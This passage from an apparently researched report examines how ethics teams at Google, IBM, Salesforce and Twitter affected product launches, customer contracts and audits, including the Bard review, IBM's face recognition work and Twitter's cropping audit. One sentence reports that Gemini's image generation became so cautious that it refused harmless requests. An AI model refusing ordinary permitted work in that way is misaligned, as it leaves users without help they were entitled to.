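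Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She offered to remove her name if Google explained the review and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she said, she would discuss a date for leaving. In December Google ended her employment immediately and said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, ordered an investigation. Afterward, Dean announced changes to how Google handled some departures and how it reviewed research papers on sensitive subjects.

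Mitchell publicly criticised how Google had treated Gebru and raised concerns about censorship of research. In January 2021 she used a script to search her work account for emails that she believed documented discrimination against Gebru. An automated system locked the account. Google dismissed Mitchell in February after a five-week investigation, saying she had copied thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts.

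These departures are poor evidence about Google's launch reviews. Lemonaid had voted down the lending project only two months before Gebru left, and nothing suggests that her departure weakened the committee's powers. They are better evidence about job security. Product reviewers could see that two prominent colleagues had lost their jobs after open conflict with management, and some may have become more careful about what they wrote down.

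Google reorganised the research side during the dispute. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported on 18 February 2021 that the company had put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, who reported to Dean. In May Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the Ethical AI team who left in early 2022 for an institute Gebru had founded, told Tech Brew (2022) that this "definitely hasn't happened" and that the promise seemed more like marketing. Croak replied that Google was still expanding its responsible AI teams and its spending on them, but the reply Tech Brew quoted gave no headcount.

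A similar disagreement, which a published headcount would also have settled, came up in March 2023. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) cites a Financial Times report that Google had eliminated an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs. A Google spokesperson called the claims inaccurate and said the company was still investing in the teams.

### The Bard review

Large language models, the subject of Gebru and Mitchell's paper, became urgent business for Google when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google responded with a chatbot called Bard, later renamed Gemini, which it opened to the public in March 2023.

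Gennai's team evaluated Bard's risks before the launch and found that it was not ready and could cause harm, but Gennai overruled the evaluation, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, which summarised Bloomberg News reporting that cited people familiar with the matter. In 2023, the New York Times published a more serious allegation, that someone had changed the review itself, and an anonymous former employee later repeated it. According to the account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, the reviewers considered the model unsafe and said Google should not turn it on, and Gennai edited their responses before passing the product up to the company's leaders.

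Gennai defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations did not typically go through the usual review steps. She also said she had not made the decision alone, because an executive group had "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google told Fox Business that the allegations were old, came from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

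In the two replies these outlets reported, Gennai did not deny that reviewers had objected. The disagreement is mostly about whether their objection was supposed to affect the decision to release the product. If Gennai is right, her reviewers were meant to describe the risks of an experimental product, and executives were meant to decide whether to release it. If the former employee is right, those executives may never have seen what the reviewers actually recommended, which would be worse because advice that never reaches executives can't influence them.

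Either way, the reviewers in this case had less power than Lemonaid had shown in 2020. Losing a lending client would have changed little for Google, whereas ChatGPT threatened the search business it depends on. It also mattered a lot that the product was called an "experiment". A preview that anyone can sign up for exposes the public to many of the same risks as a finished product, so a review process that is less strict for previews is weakest when the company is in a hurry. This is uncomfortably close to the company invented by Biddle and colleagues, whose ethics office has real power except over urgent launches.

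The reviewers may have won smaller concessions. Google released Bard with disclaimers and limited its use at first, which are common results of a review that fails to stop a launch. Google also reported that testing had found situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human. It then limited the chatbot's use of personal pronouns for itself and its claims to be human, a change users could notice. Google did not credit the change to a particular team, and a product team might have made it anyway to avoid embarrassment.

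The former employee also said that staff submitted cases through an online form called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, shortened to CHAOS. The form sent no alerts, and reviewers had no deadline unless the submission mentioned a planned launch, so a case could wait unread while its reviewer was on holiday. Many reviewers had no technical background. They could ask product teams to run tests, but the teams could refuse because they reported to different leaders. All of this comes from one anonymous person with an evident grievance, and Google rejects the account in general terms, but it is at least plausible for an office whose workload was growing very fast.

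### The end of Responsible Innovation

Google counted more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before. Most concerned putting generative AI models into products. The figure covers the whole company, and some product divisions had developed their own review processes, so Responsible Innovation may not have done all the reviews. The figure doesn't show how many products the reviewers stopped or changed.

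One decision from these reviews is public. Reviewers discussed whether Google should let users generate photorealistic images of people. They weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators who could not afford professional photos. Google decided to offer the technology with strict testing and safety filters. This was a conditional approval, much like Microsoft's decision on synthetic voices.

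By January 2024 the team was breaking up. Gennai had left suddenly, and about 90% of the staff had moved to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Fox Business reported that staff also moved to the Office of Compliance and Integrity. Both groups were under Kent Walker, the president of global affairs.

Google had explained this kind of change in its 2023 update, saying it was folding AI reviews into its company-wide risk management system so that they could cover more products and keep up with new laws. This approach has some merit, because a check built into the launch process can catch every product that passes through it, including those a separate team might not hear about. Moving to global affairs also put the reviewers outside the product divisions, which should make it harder for an impatient product manager to punish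 them.

The former employee also told Fox Business that after the move, reviewers went from asking how a model might affect its users to asking what business risk it posed to Google. For many products the two questions have the same answer. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, for example, harms both users and Google's reputation. The answers differ when the person harmed has little power over the company. A borrower turned down by a biased system may never learn that Google built it. A reviewer looking only at business risk could have approved the lending project that Lemonaid rejected, as long as the contract made the bank responsible for legal compliance.

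In February 2024, soon after the breakup became public, Google had to switch off Gemini's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. The breakup does not explain this failure well, since much of the development and review must have happened earlier. The episode is better evidence that even a formal review of image generation that considers deepfakes can miss a more ordinary failure.

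### Dropping the pledges on weapons and surveillance

The four kinds of application that Google's 2018 principles ruled out were:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

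In February 2025 Google removed the list. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month, says the new principles centre on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Their core commitment is to pursue AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

Google had always applied that balancing test to technologies likely to cause harm. The change was that it removed the separate prohibitions on weapons and surveillance, which makes it harder for a reviewer to reject a proposal. In 2019, a reviewer who received a proposal for a weapon could point to the sentence that ruled it out, and the sales team had to explain why the sentence didn't apply. With only a balancing test, the reviewer has to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit, against colleagues who can say how much the contract is worth.

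Google's old pledges were narrower than people sometimes remember. They did not exclude military customers, and the surveillance pledge let Google decide which norms were internationally accepted. Google also said when it published the list in 2018 that it might change. Removing the list did not by itself put a weapon on the market. Judged by the same standard as ethics teams' successes, the removal matters only if Google takes on work it would previously have refused.

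Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that other bodies, such as the G7 group of large economies, had since produced frameworks. This is a reasonable ground for revising principles written in 2018, but a weak one for dropping a promise about weapons, since wider use of chatbots does not make weapons less dangerous. A better argument would be that elected governments have legitimate military uses for AI and that a blanket refusal leaves the work to less careful suppliers. The views of Google's ethics staff on the change are not publicly known.

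### Who reviews launches in 2026

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate review processes for models and for the applications built on them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of new models. Applications, such as a new feature in Google's Chrome browser, go through central expert risk reviews and forums that specialise in particular kinds of application. Google said in its 2025 report that executives with expertise in responsible AI examine test results and safeguards before deciding on a launch. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on long-term risks from AI that could match human abilities, but does not approve launches.

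Google's description of these forums names none of the three committees from 2021. Lemonaid and Iced Tea may still exist among the unnamed application forums, or Google may have closed them. The Cloud division's public emphasis had already shifted by 2023, when Google described its responsible AI team as helping business customers manage risk. Under its "shared fate" model, selected customers test the tools against their own principles. This helps customers that have principles, but it protects a loan applicant less than a committee that can refuse the customer does.

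The forum for models is the less independent one, since DeepMind both builds the models and approves them. DeepMind has its own vice president for responsibility, Helen King, who introduced the latest report with Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). But an executive inside DeepMind who objects to a model is objecting to the work of close colleagues, and Google has not published the forum's votes or said who can overrule it.

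Testing has also become more automated. In 2022 Moore told Kahn that it made him "really angry" to hear anyone claim that an automatic system could check for ethical problems. Google now combines automated attacks on its own products with testing by human experts, who completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 looking for harmful content and unexpected behaviour. This doesn't contradict Moore, who was concerned with judging what a system is for. Software can try thousands of harmful prompts in an afternoon, but Lemonaid could not have used it to decide whether to sell credit scoring to a bank.

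Users can see some of the resulting safeguards. For instance, when Gemini carries out tasks in Chrome, it must get the user's confirmation before making a payment or posting on social media. It isn't clear from the published account whether a reviewer insisted on this or the engineers had always intended it, and the same is true of Microsoft's similar rule for Copilot Cowork.

The launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 tested whether Google would keep its own rules under competitive pressure. In February, Google had said that it regularly published technical reports and model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities, limits and risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was its most capable model at the time, but Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April that the key safety report was still missing. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international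 summit. When Google launched Gemini 3 later that year, it published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to release, and outside evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had early access. The April criticism may have influenced these steps as much as anyone on the Launch Review forum did.

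## IBM and Salesforce: refusing customers and restricting uses

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's ethics board refused to adapt face recognition software to spot fevers and masks. Since April 2019, Salesforce has barred customers from using its software to sell certain firearms. Both companies have also taken immigration work that critics say conflicts with their stated values.

### Why the contract matters

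IBM and Salesforce sell mainly to businesses and governments, which use the software on their own customers, staff or suspects. The two companies rarely deal with those people. Much of what the companies sell is also so general that it has no harmful feature to remove. A hospital and a border agency can recruit staff with the same program, so any objection is to the customer or how the customer uses it.

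Ethics staff at such a company can therefore argue for refusing the customer or for forbidding a use in the acceptable use policy, the contract terms that restrict how customers use a product. Refusing a customer requires no further effort because the customer never gets the software. A ban on a use covers thousands of customers without a review of each deal, but the company has to find out when somebody breaks the rule.

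Violations are hard to detect because a company that sells privacy can't easily search its customers' records. In *Can vs. Should*, an LRN podcast interview, Rob Katz, a Salesforce vice president who works on responsible AI, explained that trust became the company's first value because customers were storing their data on its computers and had to believe that no other customer would see it. Microsoft had the same difficulty detecting violations by Unit 8200.

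### IBM's board and the fever request

IBM set up its ethics committee in 2018, the same year Google did. By 2021 the AI Ethics Board had about 20 members, all department leaders, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, co-chaired it. Such a board has an advantage over a team of specialists because a leader who has voted against a deal is unlikely to let their staff pursue it. But the leaders presumably also answer for their departments' results, so the board is less independent than a separate office would be.

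A client wanted IBM to customise face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. The board declined and, according to Claims Journal, concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep photographs for an AI database.

IBM's board objected that the client didn't need the technology, and a more accurate version would not have changed that. By contrast, Google's Lemonaid committee objected to credit scoring for reasons that better data could, in principle, have addressed.

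The board probably deserves the credit for this refusal. Employers and shops badly wanted ways to screen people at the time, and Reuters mentioned no law or protest that forced IBM to refuse. But Montgomery is the only named source, IBM did not identify the client, and the value of the work isn't public.

Reuters also reported that IBM announced the end of its face recognition service "six months later", which is hard to reconcile with the dates. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Congress in June 2020 that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition, and the pandemic had barely begun six months before that. Reuters may have been counting to a further IBM statement in September 2020, or the gap may have been shorter than six months.

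The refusal is weak evidence that the board ended the product. Krishna wrote his letter during the George Floyd protests and called the fight against racism "as urgent as ever". The board's earlier discussion may have made the decision easier, but this isn't in the known accounts.

### The British biometrics contract

Three years later, IBM was working on face recognition again. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation published with The Verge, that the company had agreed to build a biometrics platform for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

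The Home Office's award notice (2023) dates the contract 28 June 2023 and divides the project into five stages. The first two concern fingerprint searches for the police. The third adds a face-matching algorithm to the platform for immigration records, and the fourth adds the passport collection. The fifth is "facial matching for law enforcement". The contract runs for five years, and the Home Office can extend it by three. The notice put its value at £65.7 million, later corrected to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. UKAuthority reported that the platform's uses range from asylum applications to police vetting and identifying victims.

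IBM said the contract was consistent with its commitments. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told Wilding that IBM still did not offer general purpose face recognition and that the British platform was "not used in mass surveillance". He said the platform would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs, and that it could not take in video, which is normally needed to scan a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no use of "one-to-many" face recognition was compatible with human rights law.

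One-to-many matching compares a photograph with everyone in a database to identify the person. Unlocking a phone is one-to-one matching, because the phone compares a face only with its owner's. The British platform does one-to-many matching, though IBM had criticised such systems in September 2020 as the kind "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses, and had asked for American export controls.

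Whether IBM broke its word depends on which statement one considers. The contract does not clearly breach the June 2020 letter. A platform built for one ministry is not a general purpose product, and the award notice does not specify whether IBM or another company wrote the face-matching algorithm. Mufti's point about video is also valid, because officers who need a photograph of a particular person cannot use the system to log everybody at a demonstration. The September statement is harder to reconcile with the contract, even though IBM could argue that it was worried about repressive governments and that Britain isn't one. IBM had described the technique itself as the most dangerous kind, and the final stage lets the police use it.

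The phrase "general purpose" also does not explain why IBM would accept this job after refusing the fever job, because both were custom work. The board's reasoning might explain it, since a board looking for a less intrusive method could have approved the British platform on the grounds that nobody can compare a suspect's photograph with millions of others by hand, while a guard can check a visitor's temperature that way. It isn't known whether the board reviewed the contract, and Mufti did not mention a review in the reply Wilding quoted.

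Other evidence of a retreat is weaker. In August 2020, two months after the letter, IBM took a £7 million Home Office deal connected with a new police database. Privacy campaigners objected to the images the database would make available, but the Home Office had not said how it would use them, according to Biometric Update. TechSpot noticed that Krishna's letter had disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, which could reflect a change in position or routine removal of old pages. IBM had stopped selling a face recognition product on the general market, so developers could no longer buy it, but the company continued to build face recognition systems to order.

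### Salesforce's border contract and its new office

In March 2018, Salesforce (2018) announced that US Customs and Border Protection would use its software to recruit and support agents and to "drive efficiencies around U.S. border activities". That spring the agency was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. In June more than 650 Salesforce employees signed a letter to Marc Benioff, the chief executive, asking him to reconsider the contract. "We cannot cede responsibility for the use of the technology we create," they wrote, according to Fortune (2018).

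Benioff kept the contract. Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018) reported that he called the family separations immoral in a memo to staff but said the agency was not using Salesforce's software for them. The company pledged $1 million to help the families. Benioff's claim about the software may have been accurate, but it was narrower than it sounded, because the company's March announcement had mentioned border activities as well as recruitment.

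Some of the employees also took their concerns to Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer. In December, Salesforce announced that Paula Goldman would run a new Office of Ethical and Humane Use and report to Prophet. Goldman already sat on the office's advisory council, according to Salesforce, so planning must have begun some time before. Katz later said Benioff had directed the office's creation and employees had raised many of the questions behind it. The protest therefore very likely helped create the office, although it did not end the contract.

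Salesforce's work for the border agency grew while the company was setting up the office. AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against such contracts, found that the contract that employees had protested against was worth only $836,000 and had gone to a contractor for planning, training and testing. Later in 2018 the agency bought more than $48 million of Salesforce licences. AFSC counts $100.7 million of spending on Salesforce products and services from 2018 to June 2021.

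That total leaves out the Unified Immigration Portal, which the consulting firm Deloitte built on Salesforce's platform to share information between immigration agencies. A US government audit office reported in 2021 that officials used the portal to track unaccompanied children from apprehension to shelter. Better records may well help these children, since an agency can't return a child it has lost track of to a parent. But the portal makes it harder to argue that Salesforce's software has little to do with how the government treats children at the border.

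The work has continued. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an order for Salesforce support, worth up to $6.5 million, that the border agency placed in August 2024 and that ends in September 2026. Goldman's office has had no visible effect on Salesforce's dealings with the agency. It may have argued against the contract in private, or accepted that Benioff had settled the matter before Goldman arrived.

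### The firearms rule

In April 2019, three months after Goldman started, Salesforce changed its acceptable use policy to bar customers from using its software to sell certain guns. The rule covers automatic firearms, semi-automatic ones with features such as a folding stock, guns without serial numbers, and 3D-printed guns. It also covers parts, such as magazines that hold more than ten rounds. A shop can still use Salesforce to sell an ordinary hunting rifle.

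The change applied immediately to new customers and, according to Salesforce, to "a small number of existing customers when their current contracts expire". One retailer likely to be affected was Camping World, which Salesforce had advertised as a leading customer. An analyst quoted in *How tech giant is wading into fight over Second Amendment*, a Washington Post story carried by the Daily Herald, estimated that Camping World was spending more than $1 million a year on Salesforce's e-commerce software. Moving to another supplier could cost it twice that. Camping World did not answer reporters' questions, so it isn't clear whether it stopped selling the guns, moved those sales to other software or left Salesforce.

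A rule like this has force because switching suppliers is difficult and expensive, and gun groups objected to that power. In the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce restricts services to gun vendors*, Alan Gottlieb of the Citizens Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms asked what would stop a company from blacklisting any other product it disliked. This is a reasonable worry about a supplier that customers can't easily leave, and it would apply equally to a rule that gun owners liked. Erich Pratt of Gun Owners of America hoped that competitors would serve the retailers instead. If they did, the retailers used different software, but the rule may not have changed how many people bought the rifles.

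The Post wrote that it was "unclear" whether Goldman had helped to develop the rule. Salesforce said only that it had looked at similar policies in the industry and talked to people inside and outside the company. Years later, Katz said on the LRN podcast that Salesforce had created the policy "led by the Office of Ethical and Humane Use". Katz works in that office and came to Salesforce to build up its work with product teams, so he may not have seen the decision made, but his account is plausible and specific.

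Salesforce might have adopted the rule without the office. Benioff had tweeted a call for a ban on the AR-15 rifle the day after the Parkland school shooting in February 2018, and had given $1 million to a gun-control campaign. Shopify, another supplier of e-commerce software, restricted gun sales that August, according to Business Insider. But Salesforce didn't adopt its rule until more than a year after Benioff's tweet, and within months of creating an office to write such rules. Most likely, Benioff's views made the rule possible, and the office turned them into contract terms sooner than anyone else would have.

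The rule has also lasted six years, which few other changes that ethics executives can claim have done. The July 2025 version of the policy (Salesforce, 2025) still contains it and applies it worldwide, to advertising as well as sales.

### The AI acceptable use policy

In August 2023 Salesforce added a separate policy for AI. Tech Newsday's *Salesforce unveils updated AI acceptable use policy* (2023) listed deepfakes, child abuse, the profiling of protected groups and automated legal decisions among the forbidden uses. The version that Salesforce (2025) issued on 5 August 2025 is more detailed. For all AI services, its main prohibitions are:

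- **Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects**, unless a person makes the final decision and considers more than the software's recommendation. The customer must also be open about the software's part and give the people affected a right to an explanation. For payday lending, the ban applies even when a person decides.
- **Individual advice of the kind that licensed professionals give**, such as legal or financial advice, and medical advice or diagnosis for consumers. Professionals may use the software to help them if a qualified person checks the output.
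- **Predicting or sorting people by protected characteristics.** The list includes race, religion, political opinions, health and the likelihood of committing a crime. There are exceptions for detecting fraud and security breaches and for reducing bias.
- **Social scoring**, where someone's behaviour or personality leads to unfair treatment in an unrelated setting, and predicting crime from personality profiles alone.
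- **Emotion detection at work or in education**, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **Some face recognition**, including building databases from scraped photographs and identifying people live in public for the police, unless the law expressly allows it.
- **Manipulation and deception**, including exploiting people's age, disability or poverty.

Customers may not use generative AI to develop or sell weapons, to make political campaign material for the public, or to produce sexual content. They must also disclose when people are dealing with a bot, unless a human is involved.

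Goldman announced the first version, but much of the policy probably has causes outside her office. In the announcement, Salesforce (2023) said the policy would bring it into line with the expectations of partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Salesforce builds products on their models, so it would have had to pass on some of their restrictions anyway. Several of the 2025 clauses, including those on social scoring, scraped face databases and emotion detection at work, closely follow the practices that the EU's AI Act has banned since February 2025.

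Salesforce's policy is also looser in places than a case-by-case refusal. A bank may use Salesforce's AI to help decide who gets a loan if an employee makes the final decision, whereas Google's Lemonaid turned such work down. An employee who approves 200 recommendations a day may meet that condition without giving any of them much thought.

A customer that breaks Salesforce's AI policy commits a "material breach" of its contract, which normally allows the supplier to end the agreement. Yet Salesforce also makes each customer "responsible for determining if its use of these technologies is safe", so the customer is the first to judge whether its own use is acceptable. There seems to be no public case of a customer losing access under the policy, though some may have dropped plans after reading the terms without outsiders knowing. On its older rule against hate and violence, Salesforce says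 it consults outside lists of hate groups and will "investigate and take appropriate action" when it learns of a prohibited use, but it gives no examples or numbers.

### Goldman's place in the product organisation

Goldman is now also an executive vice president of product. In *From Code to Conscience*, an interview on a site for Salesforce developers, she said that her staff work on product plans from the start. They take the products most likely to affect people's lives and "try to break them before they ship". They have also worked on features that let customers monitor an AI system for toxic language.

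Katz said that requests from these embedded staff compete with the engineers' other work. The ethics staff and the product team divide the requests into must-haves and nice-to-haves. They list the nice-to-haves for a later version as "ethical debt", a term modelled on "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts they will have to fix later. For instance, a team might release an AI tool with a basic feature that explains its answers and list a better one for a later version.

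This gives the ethics staff a place in the process that an outside adviser would not have, since engineers can see the request next to their other work and schedule it. It also gives the product team an acceptable way to postpone the work. Recording ethical debt does no good unless someone makes the team complete the postponed work, and Katz did not say how much of it Salesforce has completed. Neither he nor Goldman said that her office could hold back a release over a missing must-have.

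Being in the product organisation probably gives Goldman more influence over how products work but less independence from the people who build them. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team even though it worked closely with designers, but Goldman is much more senior than anyone on that team was. She still held the job in September 2026, when she published a book, *Manage the Machine*. Her nearly eight years in the post, a long time in this line of work, suggest that Salesforce finds the office useful, but an office that rarely interfered with large sales would have survived too.

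### The pitch to immigration enforcement

Working closely with product teams helps less with the question that employees raised in 2018, which was whom the company should sell to. It came up again in October 2025, when the New York Times reported on internal documents about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants. Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch* summarised them. A five-page memo dated 26 August offered to help ICE hire 10,000 new officers and agents quickly. A spreadsheet listed possible ICE contracts, and a presentation outlined how AI could help the agency analyse reports to its tip line and strengthen investigations.

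Salesforce did not dispute the documents' authenticity but said it could not comment on them, according to KTVU. The company pointed out that it had worked with the Obama and Biden administrations and that Microsoft, IBM and Palantir also had contracts with ICE. This is evidence that Salesforce is not unusual, but it doesn't address whether helping to nearly triple the agency's workforce during a campaign of mass deportation differs from the earlier work.

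Salesforce had revised its AI policy three weeks before the memo, and the revised policy would limit some of the uses the presentation described. ICE could not use the software to rank people named in tips by how likely they were to commit crimes. If the software contributed to a decision to detain someone, an officer would have to make the final decision, and the person detained would have a right to an explanation of the software's role. An enforcement agency might well resist that condition. But the policy would probably allow ICE to use the software to sort and summarise tips, and to recruit staff if people made the hiring decisions. Salesforce's general policy bars companies that run private prisons and detention centres in the United States from using its software to manage them, but has no similar rule for ICE, which sends people to these facilities.

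To enforce even these limits, Salesforce would have to confront the US government, its biggest customer. The firearms rule, by contrast, affected a few retailers and matched what Benioff had already said in public. The reports on the ICE documents do not say whether Goldman's office reviewed the pitch or whether ICE bought anything as a result.

Employees circulated petitions against the ICE work that October. In February 2026, at a company event in Las Vegas, Benioff joked to international staff that ICE agents were in the building monitoring them. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding that he end business with the agency, more than twice as many as had signed in 2018. Salesforce had not responded to questions about it when HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026) was published.

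## Twitter: a published audit, a removed feature and a dismissed team

Twitter's ethics team could publish unflattering research about the company's own products, and did so twice in 2021, whereas Timnit Gebru's employment at Google ended in a dispute over publishing a critical paper. Twitter's team had no known power to block a launch. Elon Musk dismissed the team a week after buying Twitter in October 2022. In January 2026 the platform, by then called X, faced a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. X's safety staff had struggled to find out whom to warn.

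### A team that could publish

Rumman Chowdhury led responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture before founding Parity AI, a start-up that helped companies audit their models. In early 2021 Twitter hired her and the start-up's staff. She took over Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to Facebook's owner).

The team was part of engineering. SlashGear's *Twitter says its algorithms favor tweets with right leaning political content* gives Chowdhury's title as director of software engineering, and her staff were engineers, researchers and data scientists. In Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021), Chowdhury said the team regularly met some of the company's most senior people. She had written a questionnaire that sorted Twitter's models into high, medium and low risk. Her staff would then test the models with the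 engineers who ran them. The team's goal was to be "trusted consultants".

In *Introducing responsible machine learning initiative*, an April 2021 announcement, Twitter promised to share research, including some failed attempts to fix problems, and said the team's work might lead it to remove an algorithm. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that a job that only produced papers would be a disappointment, because academics could do that too. By her standard, the team's record depends on what changed in the product.

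### How the cropping audit worked

In 2018 Twitter began using software to crop photographs for the timeline. The software, trained on eye-tracking data, gave each part of a picture a "saliency" score, a prediction of how likely people were to look there first. It then cropped around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020 users posted pictures of one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person, and complained that Twitter's preview kept showing the lighter-skinned one. Others complained that it cropped to women's bodies instead of their faces. Twitter replied on 1 October, in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), that its own tests had not shown racial or gender bias. But it admitted that automatic cropping could cause harm and promised to rely on it less.

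Those tests had compared each pair of groups only 200 times. With so few trials, chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so Twitter could easily have missed a modest bias.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra ran a much larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). Yee and Tantipongpipat belonged to the ethics team, and Mishra to another research group at Twitter. They collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings, they picked one photograph at random from each group, placed the two side by side, and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point.

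A model that treated two groups equally would choose each half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported differences from that baseline of eight points in favour of women over men and four points in favour of white people over Black people. The racial gap was seven points among women and two among men. Yee and colleagues reported the widest gap between white women and Black men, with the software choosing the woman 63.5% of the time.

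Their formal measure is one group's chance of being chosen divided by the other's, and they count treatment as unequal if this ratio falls too far below one. The ratio is about 0.85 (46 divided by 54) for Black and white people and about 0.72 for men and women. The users had complained mostly about race, but the larger bias was in favour of women.

The audit did not support the complaint about women's bodies. Among 100 photographs of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, and the ones that did centered on things like the number on a sports shirt. The authors still thought such a crop could demean a woman, because people who saw it would not know the software had selected the number.

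The cause of the racial gap is less certain. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suggested that the software responded to contrast, since lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in many of the photographs. An outside user had tested faces on a white background and found a preference for Black faces, which fits this explanation.

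Cropping around a single point made the problem worse because the software always picked the higher-scoring face, even when two scores were nearly equal. If thousands of people shared a picture, every crop would cut out the same person.

Choosing at random between the high-scoring points would reduce this problem, but Yee and colleagues recommended removing the software instead. They argued that equal rates would not make the cropping fair, because the meaning of a crop depends on the post. Cutting one of two people out of a picture means something different in a post about software engineers than in one about criminals, and the software can't distinguish between the two.

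The audit used photos of celebrities, who are not typical Twitter users, and racial categories from the US census. These limits are good reasons not to treat the four-point gap as the exact rate on Twitter, but they hardly affect the argument that people should choose how their own photos are cropped.

### Who ended automatic cropping

Twitter began testing uncropped photographs in March 2021 and released the change to everyone on iPhones and Android phones in May. Photographs of standard proportions now appeared whole, and users could preview how a picture would look before posting it. Twitter still cropped very long or wide images, but around the centre. It published the audit on 19 May, after releasing the change.

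The users who complained publicly deserve most of the credit for the change. Twitter promised to cut back automatic cropping within weeks of their posts, before it had finished the audit and before Chowdhury arrived. She told Tech Brew that the company's senior leaders had made the commitment and that it "all pre-dated me". Her account is more credible because she was declining credit for a popular change.

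The researchers may still have influenced what replaced the old system. They collected their photographs in November 2020, so early results could have reached the product team before the March test. Without those results, Twitter might have tried to repair the software instead of dropping it for most pictures. The audit also corrected the company's earlier finding of no bias, more thoroughly than anyone outside Twitter could have.

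Few changes in this field are this well documented. The record includes a dated promise, a research paper with its code and a dated release, and any user could see the difference on a phone. Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion inference was just as visible, but Microsoft did not publish a comparable test of the feature.

That summer Twitter paid outsiders to look for further bias in the cropping software. The winning entry showed that the software favoured slim, young faces with light or warm skin. Other entries showed that it disfavoured people with white or grey hair and favoured English writing over Arabic. By November the company had announced that it would stop cropping photographs in previews, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. The competition may have contributed to that decision, though Twitter had already said in May that it was working on further changes.

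### The study of political amplification

The team's other major publication was more awkward for Twitter, because politicians had long accused social networks of bias. When Twitter introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it left out a randomly chosen 1% of users, who continued to see posts from accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a sample of 4% who had the personalised timeline. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* puts the two groups at about 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts.

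The researchers followed posts by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. For each party, they measured how much more likely users with the personalised timeline were to see its posts. A score of 0% meant no difference, and 100% meant they were twice as likely to see them.

In six of the seven countries, the timeline amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. There was no statistically significant difference in Germany. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, although such systems are commonly believed to do the opposite.

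When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no link between party and amplification. The two findings can both be true because a party's reach counts each reader once, so it depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. The personalised timeline also indirectly affected the comparison group, whose members saw posts that other users had found through it. The researchers thought this probably made the measured effect too small.

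Nobody established the cause. The software might have favoured the right directly, or it might have promoted posts that drew many replies. CSMaP's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), an analysis by researchers at New York University, suggested that conservatives more often attracted many critical replies, which the ranking system may have counted as a sign of interest.

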